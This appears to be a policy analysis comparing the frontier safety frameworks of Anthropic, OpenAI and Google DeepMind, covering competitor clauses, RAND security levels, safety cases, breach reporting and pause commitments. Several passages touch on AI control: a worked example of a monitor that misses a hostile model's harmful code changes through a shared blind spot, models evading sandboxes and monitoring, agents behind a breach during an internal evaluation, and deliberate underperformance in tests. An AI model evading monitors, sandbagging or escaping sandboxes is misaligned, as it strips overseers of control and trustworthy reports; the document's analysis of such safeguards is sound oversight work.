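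- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own models until it can.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay a model.

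These commitments do the opposite of the 2024 footnote, since competitors' good conduct can require Anthropic to do more. The last one makes borrowing an explicit policy. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind developed a cheap and clearly better way to detect misuse, Anthropic would be expected to try to match it.

Appendix A leaves a gap when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless. For example, Anthropic and one competitor might be able to make strong safety arguments for their highly capable models, while a third company with similar models cannot. Anthropic's commitment to match competitors would then no longer apply, because it depends on all of them being safe. Anthropic might still have to copy the safer company's less burdensome measures, but Appendix A would not require it to delay a model.

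Uncertainty about competitors also has opposite effects under the two companies' clauses. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only after confirming what a competitor has done, so they stay in place if it can't confirm this. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and without such evidence it is free to proceed. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its judgement.

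If every developer adopted Appendix A, good conduct could reinforce itself, because each company would have to match the others once all of them could show that their models were safe. But if they all began with weak safeguards and close competition, none would have to move first. Anthropic replies in part that its own plans do not depend on other companies. Since April 2026, its policy has also stated that it may pause in situations outside Appendix A, which Anthropic said only clarified a freedom it already had.

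Anthropic can still use the marginal-risk argument, but must explain it more fully than it had to in 2024. If it finds that industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare with its own, how this affected its assessment and what benefits it expects. It must also report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, a requirement that preserves part of the 2024 promise.

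The split partly resembles the approach Google DeepMind took a year before RSP 3.0, when it presented mitigations as recommendations to the industry and left its own adoption of them uncertain. Anthropic's division is clearer because it lists what Anthropic will do even if no other company does the same, while Google DeepMind used one set of recommendations for itself and everyone else.

Anthropic may have learned from that approach, but it had its own precedents. It had already said in RSP 2.0 that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt its required safeguards, and the footnote had made its standards depend on competitors' conduct. Anthropic does not credit Google DeepMind for the split, and the two texts share no distinctive wording. It is at least as likely that the two companies independently responded to competition in the same way as that Anthropic borrowed the idea.

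### Whether any developer has used its clause

None of the three companies is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause by early December 2026. In July, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic narrowed its security requirements in May 2025, when it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that the ASL-3 standard covers. Its stated reason was how attackers were likely to get access to its models, not what competitors were doing. RSP 3.0 is a less clear case. Anthropic did not invoke the footnote, but it gave up an unconditional commitment because of competitive conditions it expected but had not yet seen. The footnote had at least required another developer to be close to a dangerous threshold.

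OpenAI is not known to have publicly acknowledged an adjustment. Because the clause requires such an acknowledgement, this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not formally used it. In its best-documented recent decision, OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra. The Safety Advisory Group could still be considering competitors' models in its ordinary reviews, which it can do without telling the public.

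Google DeepMind's use of competitors' models is harder to check for the same reason. Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the Critical Capability Levels, so the company did not need a comparison to justify releasing it. If a later model reached one of those levels, the company could rely on a comparison without announcing it separately.

Anthropic's Appendix A may be the first of these provisions to matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that that model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that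 both statements can be true.

Together they leave it unclear whether Anthropic thinks it has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently. If it does, its obligations depend on its competitors. If there were clear evidence that no competitor was close, Anthropic would have to show that catastrophic risk was contained, and delay if it could not. Appendix A would not require a delay if a careless competitor was close behind.

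## Safety cases and security levels

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a careless competitor, and Anthropic recommends that developers show that catastrophic risks are contained. Both assume that a company can say how strong its protections are. The frameworks draw on two methods for this, both from outside the AI companies. Security levels rank protections against theft by the kind of attacker they should stop. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

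### RAND's five levels

The main scale for protecting model weights comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to bribing an employee or taking over the site by military force. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. They also listed concrete measures for each level, including a number of independent layers of defence at the top three.

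| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 4 |
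| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 8 |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

RAND's researchers designed the levels with the frameworks in mind. They cite Anthropic's first RSP and OpenAI's beta, note that such policies did not yet have concrete security plans, and offer the levels as a rough blueprint. They thank Paul Christiano, Jade Leung and Vijay Bolina, among others. Leung had co-written the May 2023 paper on model evaluation while at OpenAI, and Google DeepMind credits Bolina in FSF 1.0.

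### What each developer took from RAND

Anthropic wrote in RSP 1.0 that it had developed its ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the people writing a forthcoming RAND report. It wanted non-state attackers to be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and states to succeed only at significant expense. This standard is roughly SL3 with some protection against states.

A year later, Anthropic replaced most of the specific measures with goals, and RAND's report became one item in a list of guidance to follow "where appropriate". The company still defined its standard by the types of attacker it had to stop, as RAND does. ASL-3 security had to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected that meeting this standard would require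 roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks.

RAND's higher security levels carry less weight in Anthropic's policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations to the industry name SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, but Anthropic does not promise to follow all of the recommendations itself.

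In FSF 1.0, Google DeepMind used its own scale of security levels, from 0 to 4, and matched the top four approximately to the levels in RAND's 2023 interim report. In February 2025, it switched to RAND's levels. It recommended SL2 for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. It adopted RAND's security principles but not the concrete measures, which it expected to change as research advanced.

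Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on the same source but chose different levels of protection for much the same danger. For models that help unskilled people make weapons, Anthropic required something close to SL3, while Google DeepMind recommended SL2. Google DeepMind argued that the poorly resourced attackers such a model would help are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is true, but a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, and a disgruntled employee could leak them without breaking in.

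Google DeepMind partly closed this gap in April 2026 with its level "2+", for which it lists possible additions to SL2 such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and tests that simulate well-resourced attackers. RAND has no such level. Level 2+ covers largely the same attackers as SL3, but Google DeepMind keeps SL3 as a higher step, with further measures to stop any one person from getting access alone. Outsiders therefore cannot easily place 2+ on RAND's scale.

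OpenAI did not use the scale. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI aligns its security with ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, which are general standards and assessment schemes for information security. Its controls for High models include strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and independent audits. OpenAI says these should protect against "external and internal adversaries", but does not specify how capable those adversaries might be.

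Auditors already know how to check general standards, whereas RAND presents its security levels as guidance rather than a compliance regime. But a company could pass every audit without knowing whether a criminal syndicate could steal its model weights. The two approaches can be combined, and RAND includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard among its measures for SL4.

Anthropic's 2024 list of guidance also includes SOC 2, NIST 800-53 and a safety initiative by the Cloud Security Alliance, all of which OpenAI mentions. If OpenAI's staff worked from that list, they left out RAND's report, the first item on it. The overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, though, because most large technology companies would cite similar standards.

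RAND's security levels are a clear case of a shared template, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both cite them and each could have found them without the other. The frameworks still ended up less alike than one might expect, because Anthropic first adopted RAND's measures, Google DeepMind adopted its goals, and OpenAI adopted neither. RAND left room for these differences by describing what it takes to stop an attacker while leaving developers to decide which attackers they have to stop.

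The companies' response to a newer RAND report may show whether this pattern continues. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the five-level approach to the research ideas behind models. Someone can leak these ideas in a short conversation. Anthropic had already promised in RSP 1.0 to restrict access to its training techniques.

### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from engineering, where companies use them for systems whose failure could kill people or destroy property. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives examples from cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. It is not sufficient to show that the design follows a standard or that staff used the best available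 tests.

Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model to write code. It claims that the model will not secretly plant a serious flaw in the company's safety software. It argues that such a flaw would take three separate changes, that a monitor checks every change, and that staff will withdraw the model the first time the monitor catches a harmful change. For evidence, it has testers act as a hostile model and attempt 200 harmful changes, of which the monitor misses four.

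If the misses are independent, a miss rate of 2% implies a chance of 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, that all three changes get through. But if all four misses came from the same blind spot, a model that found it could make all three changes unnoticed. The test result would still be accurate, but it would no longer support the claim. The case also covers only coding with the monitor switched on.

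### How the method reached the frameworks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, did much to promote safety cases for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes its work on provisional "sketches" of safety cases with GovAI, the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and two leading AI companies. The first published sketch, written with GovAI in late 2024, set out how a developer could argue that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

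However, the institute cannot have introduced the idea to Anthropic. In RSP 1.0, published before the institute existed, Anthropic speculated that ASL-4 might require an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures. Anthropic had little detailed guidance to follow then. *Safety Cases* (2024), published the following March, notes that little rigorous work had appeared on justifying the safety of advanced AI, and calls the subject "far from a settled science".

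Google DeepMind was using the term "safety case" by May 2024, but only for determining how robust safeguards had to be at Level 2, the third of its four levels of deployment protection. In February 2025 the company began requiring an approved safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a misuse threshold, and staff had to update the case afterwards.

Anthropic required affirmative cases in October 2024, between those two versions. In a Capability Report, it had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, much as in the institute's later sketch on cyber capabilities. In a Safeguards Report, it had to argue that protections met a standard. Much of the ASL-3 standard describes outcomes, such as attackers being highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, so this requirement is closer to the position of Buhl and colleagues than it looks, although it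 resembles a kind of objective they reject. Anthropic did not name a particular source for the safety case methods that inspired these reports.

OpenAI does not use the term "safety case" in version 2, though it refers once to a "Safeguards case". It lists claims that staff can make about a deployment, with safeguards and possible tests for each. For misuse, they can claim that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. They must address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim.

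For misaligned models, OpenAI lists five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values even in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

Ten weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had based its approach to deceptive models on developers arguing either that a model was incapable of substantially undermining human control or that automated monitoring would catch it. OpenAI's first and fourth claims are close to these two. Both companies also proposed testing the monitoring with people who simulate a hostile model. OpenAI could have borrowed these ideas, but the wording differs and OpenAI added three claims of its own. The growing literature on safety cases is at least as likely a source.

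All three developers left out some of what makes safety cases demanding in other fields. *International Agreements on AI Safety* envisages a developer proving to a regulator that its product stays within a limit the regulator has set. Under the frameworks, the company instead decides how much risk is acceptable and judges its own argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, engineers in other industries also assess how much confidence an argument deserves. None of the three frameworks sets a numerical level of confidence for a case to reach.

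### Models used inside the company

A misaligned model can do harm even if it is never released, since staff may let it write security software or run experiments. Anthropic's first framework, RSP 1.0, covered internal use. The company would log all internal use of an ASL-3 model, keep the logs for at least 30 days and check them for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by the model to act in the real world. RSP 2.0 was less specific and called for access controls and monitoring.

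Anthropic also expected to need a "strong affirmative case" about misaligned goals once a model could automate AI research. In February 2026, it explained that this case had to identify the most immediate risks from such goals and show how the company had reduced them. Its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 already covered such risks, although Anthropic had judged the model below that threshold.

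In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed monitoring and logging of "large-scale internal deployments" among its possible protections, mainly to prevent inappropriate access to dangerous abilities. OpenAI used nearly the same phrase in April 2025, when it required safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability. The phrase is too ordinary to show borrowing, and OpenAI had a different concern, that a model skilled at hacking could get around its sandboxes and monitoring, weakening the company's control over every other risk.

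Google DeepMind followed in September 2025, when it extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research thresholds. By April 2026 it had changed the reviews to cover "high-risk" internal uses instead of large-scale ones. These include automating AI research and building the company's security infrastructure.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's triggers leave opposite gaps. OpenAI requires only security controls for a model that is High in AI self-improvement, so staff could use it widely for research without safeguards against misalignment, unless it also had advanced hacking skills or could act alone over long periods. Google DeepMind reviews internal use at its research thresholds but not at its cyberattack threshold. Google could therefore widely use a model that was good at hacking but poor at research without a safety case, although Google DeepMind's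 stealth threshold might still prompt a risk assessment. Because the triggers differ, the companies probably did not copy this rule from each other.

The Hugging Face breach of 2026 supports OpenAI's concern about hacking skills, since the agents responsible were running an internal evaluation. It also shows that OpenAI's rule is ambiguous, because the framework does not specify whether an evaluation counts as large-scale internal deployment. Anthropic's current policy depends less on such definitions because its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than the company's public models, whatever staff use it for.

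## Oversight, reporting of breaches and pause commitments

The three companies judge their own safety cases, so how they respond when staff break the rules matters a good deal. OpenAI's promise on this point is closer to Anthropic's wording than any other part of its framework.

In October 2024, Anthropic promised to investigate and track "any reported or otherwise identified potential instances of noncompliance with this policy". If a report proved true, it would take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Six months later, OpenAI made the same promise, using both phrases in the same order, but added "appropriately" before "investigate" and left out Anthropic's commitment to document its response.

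Anthropic kept the passage unchanged in RSP 2.1, the version OpenAI cites. The wording appears in neither company's first framework. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic only planned a reporting policy that would allow anonymous feedback, and OpenAI's beta framework had no rule on breaches.

Both phrases sound like a corporate compliance manual, so lawyers at the two companies might have started from the same template. OpenAI might also have taken some of the wording from its Raising Concerns Policy, which the passage links to, but that would not explain how Anthropic came to use it.

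A shared manual might explain one matching sentence, but probably not the similarities between the surrounding chapters, so OpenAI very likely adapted Anthropic's text. Both chapters have two parts. Anthropic's are titled "Internal Governance" and "Transparency and External Input", and OpenAI's are titled "Internal governance" and "Transparency and external participation". In both documents, the first part has an item labelled "Noncompliance" and the second opens with one labelled "Public disclosures". OpenAI also calls its document "this policy" in this chapter, as Anthropic does, but calls it a framework elsewhere.

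OpenAI does not acknowledge this. Its footnote on Anthropic credits only the paired reports, as one example of what OpenAI had learned from the field. If OpenAI adapted a passage this closely without credit, the lack of credit elsewhere in the document is weak evidence that it worked alone.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI took the promise to investigate but little of the system around it.

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 |
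|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified; staff use the Raising Concerns Policy |
| Anonymous reports | Allowed | Not mentioned |
| Protection from retaliation | Promised | Not mentioned |
| Reports about the person in charge | Go to at least one board member | No separate route |
| What the board learns | Prompt notice of breaches that pose material risk; regular updates on substantial cases | Not specified |
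| What the public learns | Periodic information on reports of possible breaches | Not specified |

OpenAI's separate policy may cover anonymity and retaliation, so these gaps do not show that its staff lack protection. The company's structure also partly explains the missing board route. Anthropic's officer approves decisions under the RSP and receives complaints about how the company carries it out, so staff need another route for complaints about the officer. OpenAI has no such officer, but its employees might still want to report the chief executive or the head of safety, and the framework does not specify who would handle those reports.

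Another likely reason is that a promise to investigate is easy to add, while a named officer and regular board reports take staff time and create a record that could embarrass the company.

The breaches Anthropic disclosed in 2024 were minor. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it replaced some sample autonomy tasks without updating its policy, which could be read as requiring an update. Anthropic judged that these and its other lapses posed minimal risk, but concluded that it needed to track compliance better.

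Anthropic has since rewritten the passage. RSP 3.4 lets staff choose who receives a report, and the options include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they prove true. Anthropic kept the phrase about corrective action, but the longer phrase now appears only in OpenAI's framework. The wording of Anthropic's duty to investigate is also slightly narrower, because it now mentions only reported breaches.

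### Oversight bodies that did not spread

Anthropic created the Responsible Scaling Officer role in RSP 1.0. Every quarter, the officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust on how far the company had carried out the policy and on any deficiencies. Anthropic later added duties such as checking that major contracts fit the policy, making sure the work had enough resources, and interpreting unclear passages.

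At OpenAI, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group does the comparable advisory work. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair rotates. This arrangement brings in more kinds of expertise and regular fresh opinions, but no member is accountable for the whole framework year after year. The weakness of Anthropic's arrangement is that it relies heavily on one person's judgement.

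Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to copy than an officer or a committee, which a competitor can add within its existing management. The Trust is an outside body that helps choose the board, so adopting one changes who controls the company. Google owns Google DeepMind and would have to give up some control of its subsidiary. OpenAI already has a board committee to oversee safety decisions, so it may see little need for a second body.

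OpenAI's board nevertheless has weaker guarantees than it did in 2023. In the beta framework, OpenAI promised to give the board appropriate documents without being asked and to have leadership consult it when appointing the Safety Advisory Group. Neither promise is in version 2. The board's safety committee can still demand reports and review decisions, but it has to know what to ask for. Anthropic was strengthening its board's oversight at the time, since RSP 2.0 required executives to send the board their reasoning before a deployment went ahead.

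Version 2 also stopped assigning work to the Preparedness team by name, although that team had run most of the process under the beta. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Even if the report was right, disbanding the team would not in itself have breached version 2.

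### Reviews by outsiders

In RSP 2.0, Anthropic promised to have an outside party review roughly once a year whether it had followed its main procedures. It noted that nobody had done this for such a policy before. The review covers compliance, not whether the company reached the right conclusions, so a reviewer would catch a test that staff ran three days late but might pass a badly designed test if staff ran it on time.

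Under OpenAI's beta, independent auditors would instead check the scorecard's test results, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. The auditors might have caught the badly designed test. In version 2, OpenAI replaced these audits with outside evaluations that it arranges when it thinks a deployment needs deeper testing and when they are "available and feasible". It did not adopt Anthropic's compliance review.

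The obvious reasons are cost and exposure, since an auditor needs access to confidential work and may produce an unwelcome finding just before a launch. OpenAI also said in version 2 that it was releasing models more often and needed methods that could keep up. That is a fair reason not to repeat every test for every model, but a yearly compliance review would not have slowed individual releases.

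In 2026, Anthropic added a second kind of outside review, in which experts assess the reasoning in its Risk Reports. Under RSP 3.4, Anthropic gives a reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer has to say whether the information is sufficient, the analysis is sound and the redactions are reasonable, and where they disagree. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

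Anthropic has to meet these demanding terms in only two situations. The first is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has redactions that keep outsiders from properly judging the report's conclusions. The second is when the trust asks for a review, a power it gained in April 2026. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it could avoid the requirement in the first situation by being slow to recognise that one had. The trust's power is a useful check on this, particularly because the trust must also approve the reviewers.

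OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have copied this review, and neither publishes an equivalent of the Risk Reports for outsiders to assess. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group ask independent experts for an opinion but does not require them to publish it. OpenAI also covers "external expert input" in its Frontier Governance Framework, so legal requirements could explain any later resemblance to Anthropic's practice.

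### Safety drills

OpenAI's safety drills had a counterpart at Anthropic. In its beta framework, OpenAI recommended holding drills at least once a year, so that staff could build "muscle memory" for emergencies and test how the company would respond under commercial pressure. Three months earlier, Anthropic had promised to document and test its procedures for pausing training, restricting access to models and responding to vulnerabilities. RSP 2.0 later required exercises for incidents such as stolen weights and severe jailbreaks.

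OpenAI may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but emergency drills are common in many industries, and the two texts share no distinctive wording.

Both companies later removed the drills from their frameworks. OpenAI "deprioritized" them in 2025 in favour of continuous red-teaming, and Anthropic's exercises are missing from the governance commitments in RSP 3.4. Red-teaming tests whether an attacker can get past a safeguard, so it does not fully replace drills, which test whether people know whom to call and are willing to stop valuable work.

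Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. A team that has never practised this could easily spend the half hour working out who has the authority to order a pause.

### The promise to pause

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or developing models if safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's interest in such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP. Each company's commitment has a different trigger.

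| Framework | What triggers it | What stops | When work can resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | A model shows warning signs before the next level's containment measures are ready | Training | The measures are in place, or Anthropic has updated its policy after a false alarm |
| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | The risk is still Critical with safeguards in place | Work to increase capabilities | Safeguards bring the risk down to High |
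| RSP 2.0 | A model in training matches one that needs ASL-3 security, which Anthropic does not yet have | Training of the new model | The security is in place and sufficient |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| RSP 3.4 | One of two situations that depend on competitors | Development and deployment, as needed | Anthropic can make a strong safety argument, match its competitors' safety, or no longer has a clear lead |

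In RSP 1.0, Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause and to keeping existing models available to customers during one. If a model had already passed the next danger level in training, the company would lock down the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

RSP 2.0 made a pause less likely. Suppose Anthropic has a finished model at 100 units of effective compute that needs ASL-3 security, and the security is not ready. Anthropic could move that model to an isolated network and continue training another one, and would have to stop only when the second model also reached 100 units. Missing safeguards against misuse would not require a stop, because Anthropic considered adequate security enough for training to continue.

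In its beta framework, OpenAI described pausing as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". It also exempted work that made a model safer, which is sensible because researchers may need to keep training a dangerous model to fix it. Version 2 more bluntly requires OpenAI to "halt further development", but OpenAI can resume once it has specified suitable safeguards. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so specifying them on paper should not be enough.

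OpenAI could have borrowed the idea of a pause from Anthropic's RSP 1.0, but METR is at least as plausible a source, since both companies' first frameworks refer to its work. The companies' pause triggers and exemptions have little in common.

Google DeepMind's approach is less strict because it relies mainly on reviewers approving a safety case before an external launch or a high-risk internal use. If they rejected the case, the launch would have to wait, but training could continue.

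### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, mainly because it feared that a pause by one careful company would leave less careful ones leading AI development. Anthropic still says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations where its policy does not require a pause.

Anthropic has replaced some of its firm promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It publicly grades its own progress on these goals and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot meet it. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the first goals: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

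A roadmap can keep safety work moving, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. If the company misses a security goal, it has to report the failure, whereas under the old policy it might have had to stop training.

The withdrawal is open to serious criticism. A promise to pause is most useful when a competitor is close behind and the temptation to continue is strong, and Anthropic no longer makes the promise for that case. In 2023, Anthropic said it would like all frontier developers to adopt policies like its own, but it now has a harder time asking competitors for a commitment it has abandoned.

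The decision has some merit, though. The old promise already had exceptions, and, as GovAI noted, the threat of a pause gave Anthropic a reason not to find its models dangerous.

These points are better reasons to change the commitment than to leave such a large gap in it. Anthropic could have kept a duty to pause for a fixed period, long enough for outsiders to review its reasons for continuing. Its Risk Reports must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but the company doesn't have to pause while it writes them.

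### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Although OpenAI had once called pausing a last resort, it slowed its own work less than six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), in early August OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so it slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required.

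On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns.

This was less than the complete halt that version 2 seems to call for. Some training and testing of Astra continued because it met the new security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, in keeping with the exemption in its beta. But OpenAI had not yet formally designated the model Critical, so it acted somewhat earlier than the text required.

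It is hard to tell how much the written rule contributed. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident, and the incident alone might have prompted much of the same work. But OpenAI had publicly set the rule's threshold 16 months earlier, which made it harder to treat the evidence about Astra as a purely internal matter.

By contrast, Anthropic said the same month that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Each company was judging different models under different rules, so the contrast is little evidence of whose models were safer.

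## Shared templates versus direct borrowing

OpenAI's promise to investigate breaches is so close to Anthropic's that OpenAI very likely adapted it. Most of what the three frameworks share is less specific and may come from common outlines instead. Since mid-2023, governments, METR and an industry body have given developers outlines of what a safety framework should contain. Companies that follow the same outline will produce similar documents, even if they never read one another's.

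### The forms and what they asked for

The White House announced voluntary commitments in July 2023, two months before the first framework. In RSP 1.0, Anthropic wrote that its basic deployment measures overlapped substantially with these commitments. It also referred to commitments from earlier that year when it promised to guard model weights as core intellectual property. According to METR, several companies had also committed through the White House to test their models for self-replication. Companies had therefore committed to weight security and replication tests before any of them had a framework.

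METR wrote the outline that Anthropic credits most directly. A developer following it would state which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it needs, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how others can verify that it keeps its commitments. METR hoped several developers would adopt such policies within months, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and regulators could later build on the results, so it intended some convergence.

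In October 2023, the UK government published its nine processes as a "potential menu" and mandated none of them. Under responsible capability scaling, it suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one, reassess the remaining risk, and prepare to pause. It also suggested lower "buffer thresholds", board approval of the policy, and named people accountable for key decisions.

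Anthropic already had a safety buffer, plans for a pause and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The UK government said it had gathered practices that some developers were already using, so Anthropic's RSP 1.0 was probably one of its sources. The government also had at least one company's answers before it published its menu of practices. *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces Anthropic's replies, under the same nine headings, from a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the menu came out. The government eventually listed policies from seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

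The government also suggested that developers share details of their risk assessments and safeguards with other AI companies. This makes it harder to separate shared templates from direct borrowing, because companies that followed the template would also learn from their competitors.

The Seoul commitments came next, on 21 May 2024 (UK Government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). As METR summarises them, companies promised to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. These promises cannot explain the first versions of the three frameworks, because Google DeepMind had published FSF 1.0 four days earlier and the other two companies had published theirs in 2023.

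The commitments probably had more effect on other companies than on these three. Signatories had to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR found three detailed policies in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025.

Not every company that signed the Seoul commitments went on to publish a full safety framework. The signatories listed in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* include the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade AI companies, reported in July 2026 that Z.ai had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

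In November 2024, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed five components: risk identification, thresholds, assessment, mitigation and governance. The Forum drew them from the Seoul commitments, expert advice and its members' published frameworks. It suggested testing at intervals such as every 2x, 4x or 6x increase in capabilities. Those multiples match the figures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already chosen for effective compute, so this part of the template seems to record their earlier choices.

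The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025, added legal requirements. Under the code, as METR quotes it, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also run lighter tests at set trigger points and try to keep models from deliberately underperforming.

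SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

Developers can also start from a template. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on METR's comparison of existing frameworks. For biological and chemical weapons, METR presumes that a model has reached the danger tier if it scores about as well on biology tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because their developers had taken precautions for those models. A company that used the template could adopt the three developers' judgements without reading their frameworks.

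### METR's counts

METR has measured how widely the common outline has spread. In August 2024 it identified elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks shared. In March 2025 it looked for nine such elements in nine more companies' policies, and it updated the results in December 2025. The last two columns below divide the December counts between the six companies on the Frontier Model Forum's board and the other six. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists the board companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

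| Element | March 2025, of 12 | December 2025, of 12 | Companies on the Forum's board, of 6 | Other companies, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Getting a model's full capability in tests | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
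| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

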